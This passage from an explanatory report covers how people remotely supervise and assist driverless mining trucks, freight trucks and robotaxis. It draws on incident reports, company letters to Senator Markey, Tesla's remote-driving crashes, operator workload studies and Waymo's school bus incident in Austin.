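In August 2014, driverless trucks were hauling waste on the night shift at an open pit in Western Australia. A controller directed one to turn right at an intersection and make a loop, which would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection was in the control system but wasn't marked on the ground. The driver of a water cart approaching from the opposite direction didn't expect the truck to turn.

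The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time. The cart's driver tried to get out of the way and suffered minor injuries in the collision.

The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The state regulator, WorkSafe WA, also faulted the way the mine planned roads and assigned them to trucks in its *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The mine had released the loop for use without marking the intersection or telling people what it was for. The controller's ordinary instruction was dangerous because the map in the control room didn't match what a driver could see.

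### Two trucks collide in the rain

On 16 March 2019, a fast-moving storm reached BHP's Jimblebar mine. An unloaded driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. They collided at about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was hurt. BHP told the regulator that it had not restricted the trucks' speed because the weather had changed so suddenly, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*.

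The regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place until the investigation was finished. It also stressed that the people running such systems must make sound decisions and that someone must check local conditions. A driver who feels the wheels slip can slow down without being told. Driverless trucks may need someone in the pit to report the rain and a controller to slow the whole fleet, so one late decision can leave every truck going too fast.

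A month earlier, two driverless trucks had collided at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine. According to news coverage cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, a reversing truck stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, the truck stayed still because its lidar detected a parked truck behind it, but then it reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reasonably doubt this, since some communications error seems to have been involved.

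A driverless truck later collided with an excavator at the Goonyella mine in Queensland, after which the state's inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart operations after communications outages. Restarting is dangerous because people may have walked up to the stationary trucks.

### Trucks that moved as workers climbed aboard

In December 2019, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed at a Western Australian mine, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't resume by themselves, so they sent two workers to drive the trucks away.

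The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the control system was keeping the trucks away from the protective bubble around those vehicles. The trucks were in "exception mode", which holds a truck still only while the problem lasts. They would have been safe to approach only in "suspended" mode.

Meanwhile, staff were deactivating the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared. Both trucks resumed their previous command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One worker got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

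*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state department then responsible for mine safety, found that the workers hadn't checked the lights showing the trucks' mode and that earlier communications faults might have made them less wary. Staff could also override a critical safety control, and the trucks couldn't detect a person about to board. The department told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also told them to improve training, assess the risks of letting anyone override safety controls, and consider driving stranded trucks remotely.

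An action that seemed only to clean up after a network fault removed the one thing keeping the trucks stopped, so they could move without anyone pressing a resume button. A farm worker clearing a blocked planter could face the same danger if someone elsewhere dismissed an alert without knowing that it was keeping the tractor stopped.

Recovering a truck by hand can be dangerous even after the worker is safely in the cab. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of a passing driverless truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use both cases to argue that looking for broken parts is not enough to find the risks, because all the equipment had worked as designed.

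### One supervisor and three bulldozers

The clearest failure of remote monitoring happened in May 2019 at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. A trainee under instruction was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers. They worked in parallel lanes, pushing material forward and then reversing to start again. Mine rules required drivers of other machines to stay out of a lane in use.

While the trainee was looking into a fault on one bulldozer, an excavator with a driver on board moved into the lane of another bulldozer. The second bulldozer reversed into the excavator and hit it several times while trying to reach its programmed position. The bulldozer then lost traction, and the control system stopped it about 14 seconds after the first contact. The excavator driver was trapped but unhurt, according to Australia's Mining Monthly's *Wilpinjong introduces measures after semi-autonomous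 equipment collision*.

The trainee's workstation showed the excavator only in a small side panel, while the main screen showed the bulldozer with the fault. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it entirely understandable that the trainee missed the excavator. Inexperience may have played a part, but even an experienced operator can't study a fault on one machine while closely watching two others. A controller with 25 haul trucks would have no chance of preventing collisions by watching them.

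### What the records and the code cover

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues analysed 53 summaries of driverless-truck incidents that Western Australia's regulator published between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver crossed a truck's permission line, and seven of those incidents ended in collisions. In ten incidents, trucks lost traction on wet roads, including some that water trucks had just sprayed.

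In several of the crossings, the screen meant to help the driver contributed to the problem. One driver misread a truck's position on it, and another was looking at a screen between the front seats instead of at the road. In a different case, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect the driver trusted the truck to stop. In *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9*, the regulator, WorkSafe WA, also names poor compliance with entry and parking rules as a problem, including in areas where driverless vehicles operate.

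Incident summaries can't show whether driverless trucks are safer, because they don't include the hours driven. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) examined 998 incidents at one mine. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours, and driverless trucks averaged 866, about 11 percent fewer. The most common hazard was drivers' lack of awareness for trucks with drivers, and road conditions for driverless trucks.

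Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a much larger improvement, a fall of more than 90 percent in the mine's overall incident rate over four years. Both figures could be correct, but at those average rates, switching to driverless trucks would have reduced incidents by only about a tenth. Most of the fall must reflect changes over time, perhaps as staff learned to run the system. Rio Tinto has reported roughly a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its sites with drivers.

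The code of practice covers human factors only briefly. It tells mines to consider how people respond to warnings and whether they keep out of closed areas. Its list of risks includes overriding an alarm, failing to update survey plans, and restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing what is around it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that this and similar guidance puts too little emphasis on how people and machines work together.

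The code sets no maximum number of trucks per controller, and it doesn't apply to remote operations centres, where more and more controllers now work. It also requires mines to report a driverless machine that fails to stop, but not one that fails to start when commanded. This makes sense for a safety regulator, but official incident data therefore won't show how often trucks get stuck and need a controller.

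### How much the closed site contributes

Nobody appears to have tested the same trucks both on and off a closed site, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 25 a controller could handle elsewhere. But closing the site clearly removes much of the work a person would otherwise have to do. If the trucks could meet untracked vehicles whose drivers didn't know the rules, somebody might have to watch for conflicts. People in the Coventry study monitored best with five to seven cars, and they only had to watch for stoppages.

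A stopped truck at a mine, like a stopped tractor, mainly delays the work, so the controller can leave it for a few minutes while dealing with another truck.

| What a mine can do | On a farm | On a public road |
|---|---|---|
| Control who enters and train them | Only partly, since strangers can walk in | No |
| Track every vehicle with a driver | Possible for the farm's own vehicles | No |
| Reserve road space for each driverless machine | Possible for the farm's own machines | No, other drivers can enter it |
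| Design and maintain the roads for the machines | To some extent in its own fields | No |
| Run its own wireless network | Possible, but many rely on mobile coverage | Usually relies on public networks |
| Keep trained staff nearby on every shift | Rarely | Staff may have to travel |

These advantages cost money and need constant upkeep. The water cart's tracking screen didn't help a driver who failed to understand what it showed, and the protective bubble disappeared when staff deactivated a vehicle. A mine that stopped updating its map or checking who entered the zone could become more dangerous without changing the number of trucks per controller.

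Farms can copy some of the procedures. Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021), for driverless farm machinery, acknowledges the Western Australian mining code as a source. A farm could easily adopt the rule that nobody approaches a machine until it is in a recognisably safe state. A farmer who bought a driverless tractor because workers were scarce would find it much harder to match the mine's field crews. A haulage company can train its own staff and choose which highways to use, but it can't require other drivers to carry trackers.

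## Advice only or remote driving: Aurora's trucks and Tesla's robotaxis

Aurora, a company based in Pittsburgh, uses autonomous trucks to carry freight on American freeways, and Tesla runs robotaxis on city streets in Texas. These vehicles share the road with ordinary drivers, whereas mining companies can keep strangers away from their driverless trucks. Both Aurora and Tesla employ remote operators who wait for a vehicle to request help. Aurora's operators can only advise the truck, while Tesla's can also drive the car as a last resort.

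The fullest public accounts of both designs are letters to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. He asked how often vehicles needed help and what rules the companies had on the number of vehicles per operator. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Neither Aurora nor Tesla gave the number of vehicles per operator. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate fan-out for either fleet.

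### How advice reaches an Aurora truck

An Aurora truck requests help when it meets something that calls for human judgement, such as an unusual road closure. A specialist in Pittsburgh or Coppell, Texas, then opens the assistance software, which records the session under the specialist's user ID (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The specialist sends information or a suggestion. The automated driving system looks for a safe way to act on it and ignores the suggestion if it finds none.

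Aurora's trucks accept no steering, braking or acceleration commands from outside. This protects them from a tired operator with a poor connection, and Aurora argues that it also prevents an intruder from driving them remotely.

Under Aurora's safety requirements, a truck that gets no answer from a remote operator should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. An operator's absence should therefore delay the freight without endangering anyone. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that such plans assume a vehicle can reach a safe place without human guidance. That may be difficult in long road works with a concrete barrier on each side. Aurora did not tell Markey how long a truck waits for an answer, or what it does when there is nowhere to pull off.

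An advice-only design can also leave a vehicle stranded. In a hypothetical case, a truck is stopped on the hard shoulder with a plastic bag caught in front of a sensor. The specialist can see that the road is clear, but the software can't find a safe way to follow the advice. A driver in the cab would remove the bag and drive off within two minutes, but the specialist has to send someone, who may be an hour away.

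Remote operators who can't drive the vehicle can still help cause a crash by giving it bad advice. Aurora relies on the truck to reject unsafe suggestions, but such checks can fail, as when a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer. Markey asked each company about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance had played a part. Aurora repeated that its specialists can't operate the truck, which doesn't answer the question. Motional, a robotaxi company, said it had had none.

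### How a Tesla operator comes to drive the car

At Tesla, either the car or its passenger can request help. The request joins a queue, and software assigns it to an operator in Austin or in Palo Alto, California. Operators can't connect to a car whenever they like, so they can't check on one that is in trouble if neither the car nor its passenger has requested help.

Once connected, an operator can talk to the passenger, advise the car or change its path. Tesla's letter to Markey also lists commands for locking the doors, restarting the car's systems, choosing a new destination and nudging the car forwards or backwards. The operator may take direct control only after these have failed. The system first checks the connection and the car's condition, and the automated driving system has to grant access. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

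Tesla's letter gives two answers about when remote driving can begin. One allows an operator to take control at 2 mph or less, while the other requires the car to be stationary. Under either rule, an operator can't take control of a car moving faster than 2 mph, even if it is heading for danger. Tesla says remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car quickly, without waiting for emergency services or Tesla's own field staff.

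The 10 mph limit matches a recommendation from Mary Cummings, whose drone research is described earlier, and other researchers. According to *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), they concluded that requiring an operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds would be unsafe, so operators should take over only vehicles that are travelling below 10 mph or have already pulled over.

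| Stage | Aurora | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Request | From the truck | From the car or a passenger |
| First response | Information or a suggestion | Advice, a new path or a simple command |
| If that fails | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre and waits | The operator may drive at up to 10 mph |
| If nobody answers | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre | Not stated in the letter |

### Five crashes with a remote driver

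The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies that run automated vehicles in the United States to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla kept its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential until May 2026. The descriptions showed that a remote operator had been driving in two of the crashes, and three more such crashes have followed.

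| Date and place | What the operator was trying to do | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Move a car that would not go forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | Help with navigation | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Get out of a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Pass between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | The SUV | 0.4 mph |
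| August 2026, Austin | Pass between a utility pole and a rubbish container | The container | 1 mph |

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) is the source for the details of the first three crashes, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* is the source for the August crashes. The last three crashes caused only property damage. According to Electrek, the fence crash caused a minor injury that didn't require a hospital stay.

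Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Companies file these reports only after a crash, so the data exclude takeovers that went well. Three crashes since Tesla began driverless service in January 2026 would be an excellent record for 10,000 remote drives but a terrible one for ten, and Tesla has not disclosed how many there were.

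Crashes under remote driving are still a surprisingly large share of the total. The Tesla-critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 robotaxi crashes, so a remote operator was driving in nearly one in eight. If remote driving is a rare last resort, it must account for a tiny part of the distance. If it were one mile in a thousand, operators would have crashed about 130 times as often per mile as the software. This comparison puts the operators at a disadvantage, because they drive only where the software could not continue. But it doesn't support the idea that a remote human is automatically a safer driver.

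The first two crashes also fit poorly with Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort. A Tesla safety monitor was in the car both times, behind the wheel according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, and could presumably have driven it without waiting for anyone to arrive. Tesla may have tightened its rules after these crashes and before it wrote to Markey.

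Motorhead notes that in two of the five reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the field for the driver, so a search of that field alone would miss them. Tesla also recorded its automated driving system as engaged in all five, although a person was driving, according to the descriptions. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

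### The steps of a takeover

In a remote takeover, the alert reaches the operator, who has to understand the scene, choose an action and send a command, which the vehicle then carries out. Network delay affects the alert and the command, but understanding the scene and choosing an action take up most of the total time.

If the signals take 300 milliseconds in total, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph (105 km/h). The table adds an assumed five seconds for a person to understand the scene and decide, though a complicated junction would probably take longer.

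| Delay | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Signals, 0.3 seconds | 1.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Understanding and deciding, 5 seconds | 22 m | 145 m |
| Both together | 24 m | 154 m |

The signals account for about 6 percent of the total. Halving their delay would save 4.4 metres at freeway speed, while helping the operator understand the scene one second sooner would save 29 metres. An alert that identifies the problem and shows the right camera would therefore help more than a faster network. In the Coventry study, people took 13 seconds on average to call for a remote driver. A truck at 65 mph would cover 378 metres in that time, although the participants often waited on purpose to see whether a stopped car would move off.

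These distances explain why neither company relies on a person to rescue a vehicle at speed. Aurora's truck has to keep driving safely, or find a place to stop, while the specialist is still reading the alert. Tesla's car is already stopped or nearly stopped, so the operator can take five seconds or fifty to understand the scene without the car travelling far.

An operator who is already driving remotely knows the scene, but the network delays every correction. The picture shows where the car was a moment ago, and the car moves farther before a turn of the wheel takes effect. An operator who responds to the old picture may steer too far and then have to steer back.

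Even so, delay probably does not explain most of Tesla's five crashes. In 300 milliseconds a car moves 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph and 13 centimetres at 1 mph. That might matter in a very tight gap, but it seems at least as likely that the operator misjudged the gap's width on a screen. A shorter delay would not have revealed a stump hidden in the grass. At 8 or 9 mph, the car moves a little over a metre in the same time, enough to turn a near miss into a collision with a fence. Tesla has published neither the delays nor the pictures the operators saw, so the causes remain uncertain.

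### The delays that companies reported

A 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues is the most often quoted evidence on remote driving under delay. Senator Edward J. Markey's office cites it for the finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but doesn't state whether the delay is one-way or round-trip. The office found no research or federal standard that specifies how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

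It did collect figures from the companies, and those for typical delay are one-way.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | Can remote staff drive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not published | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
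| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not published | No, apart from a 2 mph recovery tool it has used only in training |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms | No |

The delay that matters for remote driving is the round trip, which takes 380 milliseconds for Motional. If Waymo's delays are equal in both directions, its round trips take about 300 milliseconds within the United States and 500 from the Philippines. Either could be a problem for steering a car, but the extra 200 milliseconds from the Philippines hardly matter when a person spends several seconds considering a question before answering. Tesla is the only company in the table whose staff have driven vehicles remotely in service, and it gave no figure for its delay.

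Senator Markey asked how long it takes a person to start dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's instruction. Most of the replies cover only the time needed to transmit data. Waymo added that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but that doesn't show how long it takes when many cars need help at once. May Mobility's worst case of half a second also excludes any time a car spends waiting for a free operator.

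Picture quality also affects the delay. Colley and colleagues cite tests over mobile and Wi-Fi networks in which higher-resolution images took longer to arrive, so an operator may see the edge of a kerb more clearly but later than with a blurred picture.

### Choosing a path or drawing one

Advice can take several forms, and some need much more work than others. Colley and colleagues built a simulator called ROADS to compare three of them. Twenty-three people used a single monitor to guide automated cars through motorway road works. Most were in their early twenties, and none had experience of remote operation. The cars handled speed, braking and collision avoidance throughout.

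With path planning, participants chose from up to three paths that the car suggested. With waypoint guidance, they clicked a series of points for the car to follow, and with trajectory guidance, they drew its path by dragging the mouse. Getting one car through took at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoint guidance and ten with trajectory guidance, unless the participant zoomed out.

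Each participant tried every method with one, two, three and four cars. The requests all arrived at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to handle them. The main window could show only one car at a time, but a second could stay in view beside it.

| Method | Usability, out of 100 | Workload, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a suggested path | 82 | 6.1 |
| Place points | 65 | 8.0 |
| Draw the path | 58 | 9.7 |

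People missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw. They kept the cars closest to the middle of the lane when they chose from suggested paths. A better method therefore shortens both interaction time and waiting time in the fan-out formula. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. The researchers tested no more than four simultaneous requests because they had found four very demanding in earlier trials.

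The paper suggests that one to three simultaneous requests may be an appropriate range, and that two may be ideal because satisfaction was highest at that number. The second conclusion looks mistaken. According to the paper, lower scores on its scale mean greater satisfaction, but two requests scored higher than one. If that description of the scale is right, people were less satisfied with two.

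Suggested paths did well partly because one of them was always right. A real car that requests help may have misunderstood the road, so all of its suggestions could be wrong. Colley and colleagues therefore recommend suggested paths as the normal method, with waypoints as a fallback. Several companies already work roughly this way. Motional's staff approve the car's plan or propose another path, and May Mobility's staff approve or suggest driving choices. This method may lead operators to rely too much on the car's suggestions, which ROADS could not test for in an 80-minute session. It also left out network delay.

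### Ten trucks and one operator

A Swedish project called HAVOC studied the remote operator's whole job rather than a single kind of request. Fifteen employees of the truck maker Scania each supervised ten simulated driverless trucks running between two freight terminals. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced, respond to alerts, and sometimes move to a second desk with a steering wheel and pedals.

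Five things could happen on the route. A bathtub lay in the road, and the truck requested permission to cross the side line to get round it. The operator had to order a truck with a failing sensor to stop safely, and had to drive at a large puddle and at a loading dock. The fifth was road works that slowed the trucks without triggering an alert, so operators could discover them only from the growing delays in the list of vehicles.

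Several participants thought they could easily monitor ten trucks if nothing else was going on. They were less confident about handling several problems at once, and some expected the job to become boring. Several also missed alerts, even in a session of about an hour and a half, and asked for the system to show which were most urgent. The researchers chose the number ten, so the project doesn't establish it as a safe limit.

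Remote driving was harder than giving permission, at least at the loading dock. Participants found docking stressful because the narrow view made it difficult to find the right bay without hitting something. One participant wanted more information but saw no choice except to trust the system. Colley and colleagues note that people wanted a view all round the vehicle and were unsure when the automation could take over again. The differences in rated workload between the five events were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 15 people.

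Moving between monitoring, assisting and driving was easier than the researchers had expected, and participants saw it as a natural part of the work. Andersson and Söderman, by contrast, treat switching as a recurring difficulty. It may become difficult when several problems occur at once, which the Swedish sessions did not really test.

If ten trucks each need three minutes of help every two hours, at unrelated times, two or more will need it together about 2.5 percent of the time, or some 18 minutes in a 12-hour shift. But trucks on the same route run into the same puddle and the same closed lane one after another, so an operator on a freight route should expect much more overlap. For its robotaxis, Zoox says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its operators are and can bring in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or offer fewer rides.

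### Shifts and breaks

Aurora runs its trucks day and night, and its specialists work 12-hour shifts. They alternate between four days on with three off and three days on with four off, an average of 42 hours a week. The other companies that gave details have shorter shifts.

| Company | Shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks of unstated length, away from the desk |
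| May Mobility | 8¼ hours including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Tesla | Typically 7½ hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch |
| Waymo | About 9 hours, including night shifts | Operators can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

May Mobility, which runs its assistance from Ann Arbor, Michigan, has the most specific rule on breaks. Its operators work for 6 hours and 55 minutes and get 80 minutes of breaks. If Tesla's three breaks are evenly spaced, its operators work for almost two hours at a stretch, compared with 75 minutes at May Mobility.

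The vigilance decrement should matter less on these shifts than in remote monitoring, because the operators respond to alerts. Tiredness is more likely to affect what they do after an alert. An Aurora specialist who gets a question at 4 a.m., ten hours into a night shift, has to go from doing very little to understanding an unfamiliar scene within seconds.

An Aurora truck that gets no answer from a specialist should pull off the road by itself, which offers some protection if the specialist has fallen asleep at the desk, as Chirgwin saw several mine controllers do. It offers less protection if a drowsy specialist answers quickly and wrongly. Fatigue is a more direct risk at Tesla, where a tired operator may be steering the car.

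All four companies tell operators to stop if they are too tired, but the consequences of admitting it differ. Aurora promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue, and May Mobility takes tired operators off duty without disciplining them. Tesla also allows operators to stop if they report symptoms, but warns that drowsy driving leads to immediate removal from the work and possibly dismissal. A Tesla operator who realises mid-shift that they have been driving while drowsy therefore has a reason not to report it.

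The companies described these rules themselves, and none of the four gave Markey any results. Aurora records every session and links it to the specialist who handled it, so it could check whether answers become slower or less accurate towards the end of a night shift. Without such a comparison, outsiders cannot tell whether 12 hours is too long for this work.

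## Waymo's remote assistants and the wrong answer in Austin

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs remote assistants who answer questions from its cars but leave the driving to the software. On 12 January 2026, one of them gave a wrong one-word answer to a stopped car in Austin, Texas, and the car started moving and drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Unlike in Tesla's five remote-driving crashes, nobody was steering the car remotely.

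### How a question reaches an agent

A Waymo car requests advice when its software classifies a situation as ambiguous, even if the car could confidently continue without help. Waymo explained in its February 2026 letter to Markey that the request goes to an available agent whom it has certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether the cabin is empty or clean or, in harder cases, suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and it may use the answer, delay acting on it or reject it. The agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, probably from a different car.

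In an example from Waymo, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, the agent proposed a path back into the road, and the car took it. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with crashes, police officers and tow trucks.

Waymo says its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests for help before a remote agent replies. For example, a van that seems to be parked may drive off. This saves the agents work, but it also means the requests they do answer tend to involve situations that stayed unclear for several seconds.

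The agents don't watch the cars between requests, and Waymo doesn't expect them to notice trouble unprompted. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, who monitor a flight for its whole duration.

### What 43 vehicles per agent means

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, including the Event Response Team. Around half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo doesn't publish a ratio of vehicles to agents, so the newsletter AV Market Strategist divided the two numbers and got about 43 vehicles per agent, according to the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen (2026).

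A Waymo agent has no vehicle to think about until a request arrives, and then has one. Nobody at Waymo monitors 43 vehicles, although the magazine describes the result as the number each operator monitors. The Coventry study's limit of five to seven cars doesn't apply, because it was for continuous watching.

The figure also includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. If the cars average 15 mph when they are out, about 1,600 are running at a time, or 23 per agent on duty. Keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, so there are about 10 vehicles in the fleet for each agent employed.

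Elektroniktidningen also gives ratios for WeRide and Pony AI, two Chinese robotaxi companies.

| Company | Vehicles per operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Newsletter's calculation: whole fleet divided by agents on duty |
| WeRide | 40 in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier | WeRide's statement to investors; vehicles counted not specified |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Vehicles counted not specified |
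| Pony AI | 20 | Vehicles counted not specified |

The magazine treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is, while noting that the companies operate in different places. That is a reasonable way to read WeRide's rise from 10 to 40, provided the company counted the same way both times. Comparing companies is riskier because they may count differently. Pony AI's 20 is close to the 23 estimated for Waymo if it counts only running cars, but if it counts the whole fleet, each of its operators looks after fewer than half as many cars as a Waymo agent. WeRide's ratio of 3 in Saudi Arabia may also be a poor measure of its software, since a new service needs at least one operator on duty however few cars it has.

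Waymo has grown since February. It had reached 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). An October headline in Claims Journal reported plans to quintuple the fleet to 20,000, which implies a fleet of about 4,000 cars at the time. With 70 agents on duty, there would be 57 cars per agent for a fleet of 4,000 and 286 for a fleet of 20,000. Keeping the ratio at 43 with the larger fleet would take 465 agents on duty.

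### A school bus on East Oltorf Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations, reconstructed the Austin incident partly from video. The following details come from its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

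An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the other eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

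The NTSB has not said what the agent could see. The lights were flashing, so the agent might have glanced at them while they were off, though the stop arms remained out. Seeing other cars drive past may also have led the agent to think the bus wasn't loading.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems likely to explain the wrong answer. The office's concern about licences applies to Waymo's overseas staff, and this agent was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second, and the bus had been standing there long enough for four cars to pass it.

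### The other school buses

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for months, but for a different reason. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to software it deployed widely in September 2025. A car that had slowed or stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

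Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that this was the whole problem. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that many of the videos show cars that didn't visibly stop, or even slow down, for the bus.

The car on East Oltorf Street did stop and wait for an answer, as Waymo's update was supposed to make it do. The software may therefore have worked as intended until a person told the car that there was nothing to wait for.

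In November 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened a review of whether the update was adequate. The review covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, and that opening a review doesn't mean the update failed.

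The review is also meant to determine what caused the later incidents. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the wrong answer on 12 January was a rare exception or one of several. The NTSB is investigating other cases, including one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January 2026.

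### Why the car followed the answer

Waymo's cars can reject a remote agent's advice. In the cyclist example, the agent suggested a path, and the software had a reason to wait because the sensors detected a cyclist heading into it. In Austin, the agent answered a factual question about the bus instead of suggesting a path. The only evidence against the answer was the car's own reading of the bus, and the car had sent the question because that reading was uncertain.

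Software that assumes remote agents are almost always right will rarely have grounds to overrule them. Suppose a car's software estimates a 60 percent chance that a bus's signals are on, and assumes that agents answer wrongly once in 1,000 times. In 10,000 such scenes, the signals would be on in 6,000 and off in 4,000. Agents would wrongly answer "no" in 6 of the 6,000 and correctly answer "no" in 3,996 of the 4,000. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is therefore 6 in 4,002, or about 0.15 percent. Even if the initial estimate were 95 percent, a "no" would lower it to about 2 percent. The initial estimate would have to be above 99.9 percent for the agent to be more likely wrong than right, and at that level the software would have little reason to ask.

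Waymo hasn't explained how its software weighs an answer, and the software may not calculate anything like this. But when any system relies on people to decide what it is uncertain about, giving their answers more weight makes its ability to reject them less of a protection against wrong ones.

The calculation also uses an average error rate, but the scenes that confuse software may confuse people too. Low sun behind a bus can hide its lights from both. If agents get one in ten of these scenes wrong, the chance that the signals are on after an agent answers "no" rises from 0.15 percent to about 14 percent. A car still using a rate of one error in 1,000 would drive past the bus far too readily.

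The question was also ambiguous, because a "no" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking about each separately would have given the software more to check. For example, if an agent denied that a large yellow vehicle with stop arms was a school bus, that answer might conflict with the car's own, much more confident classification.

Designers could also guard more against a wrong "no", which could send the car towards a child, than against a wrong "yes", which keeps an empty car waiting for perhaps half a minute. The software could accept one agent's "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no", much as John Deere required several reviewers to agree before restarting a tractor. This would add delay and work, and a poor picture could still mislead both agents. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever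 its signals show. Then the car wouldn't need an agent's answer, though it would sometimes hold up traffic behind an idle bus.

### Why the person asked becomes the weak point

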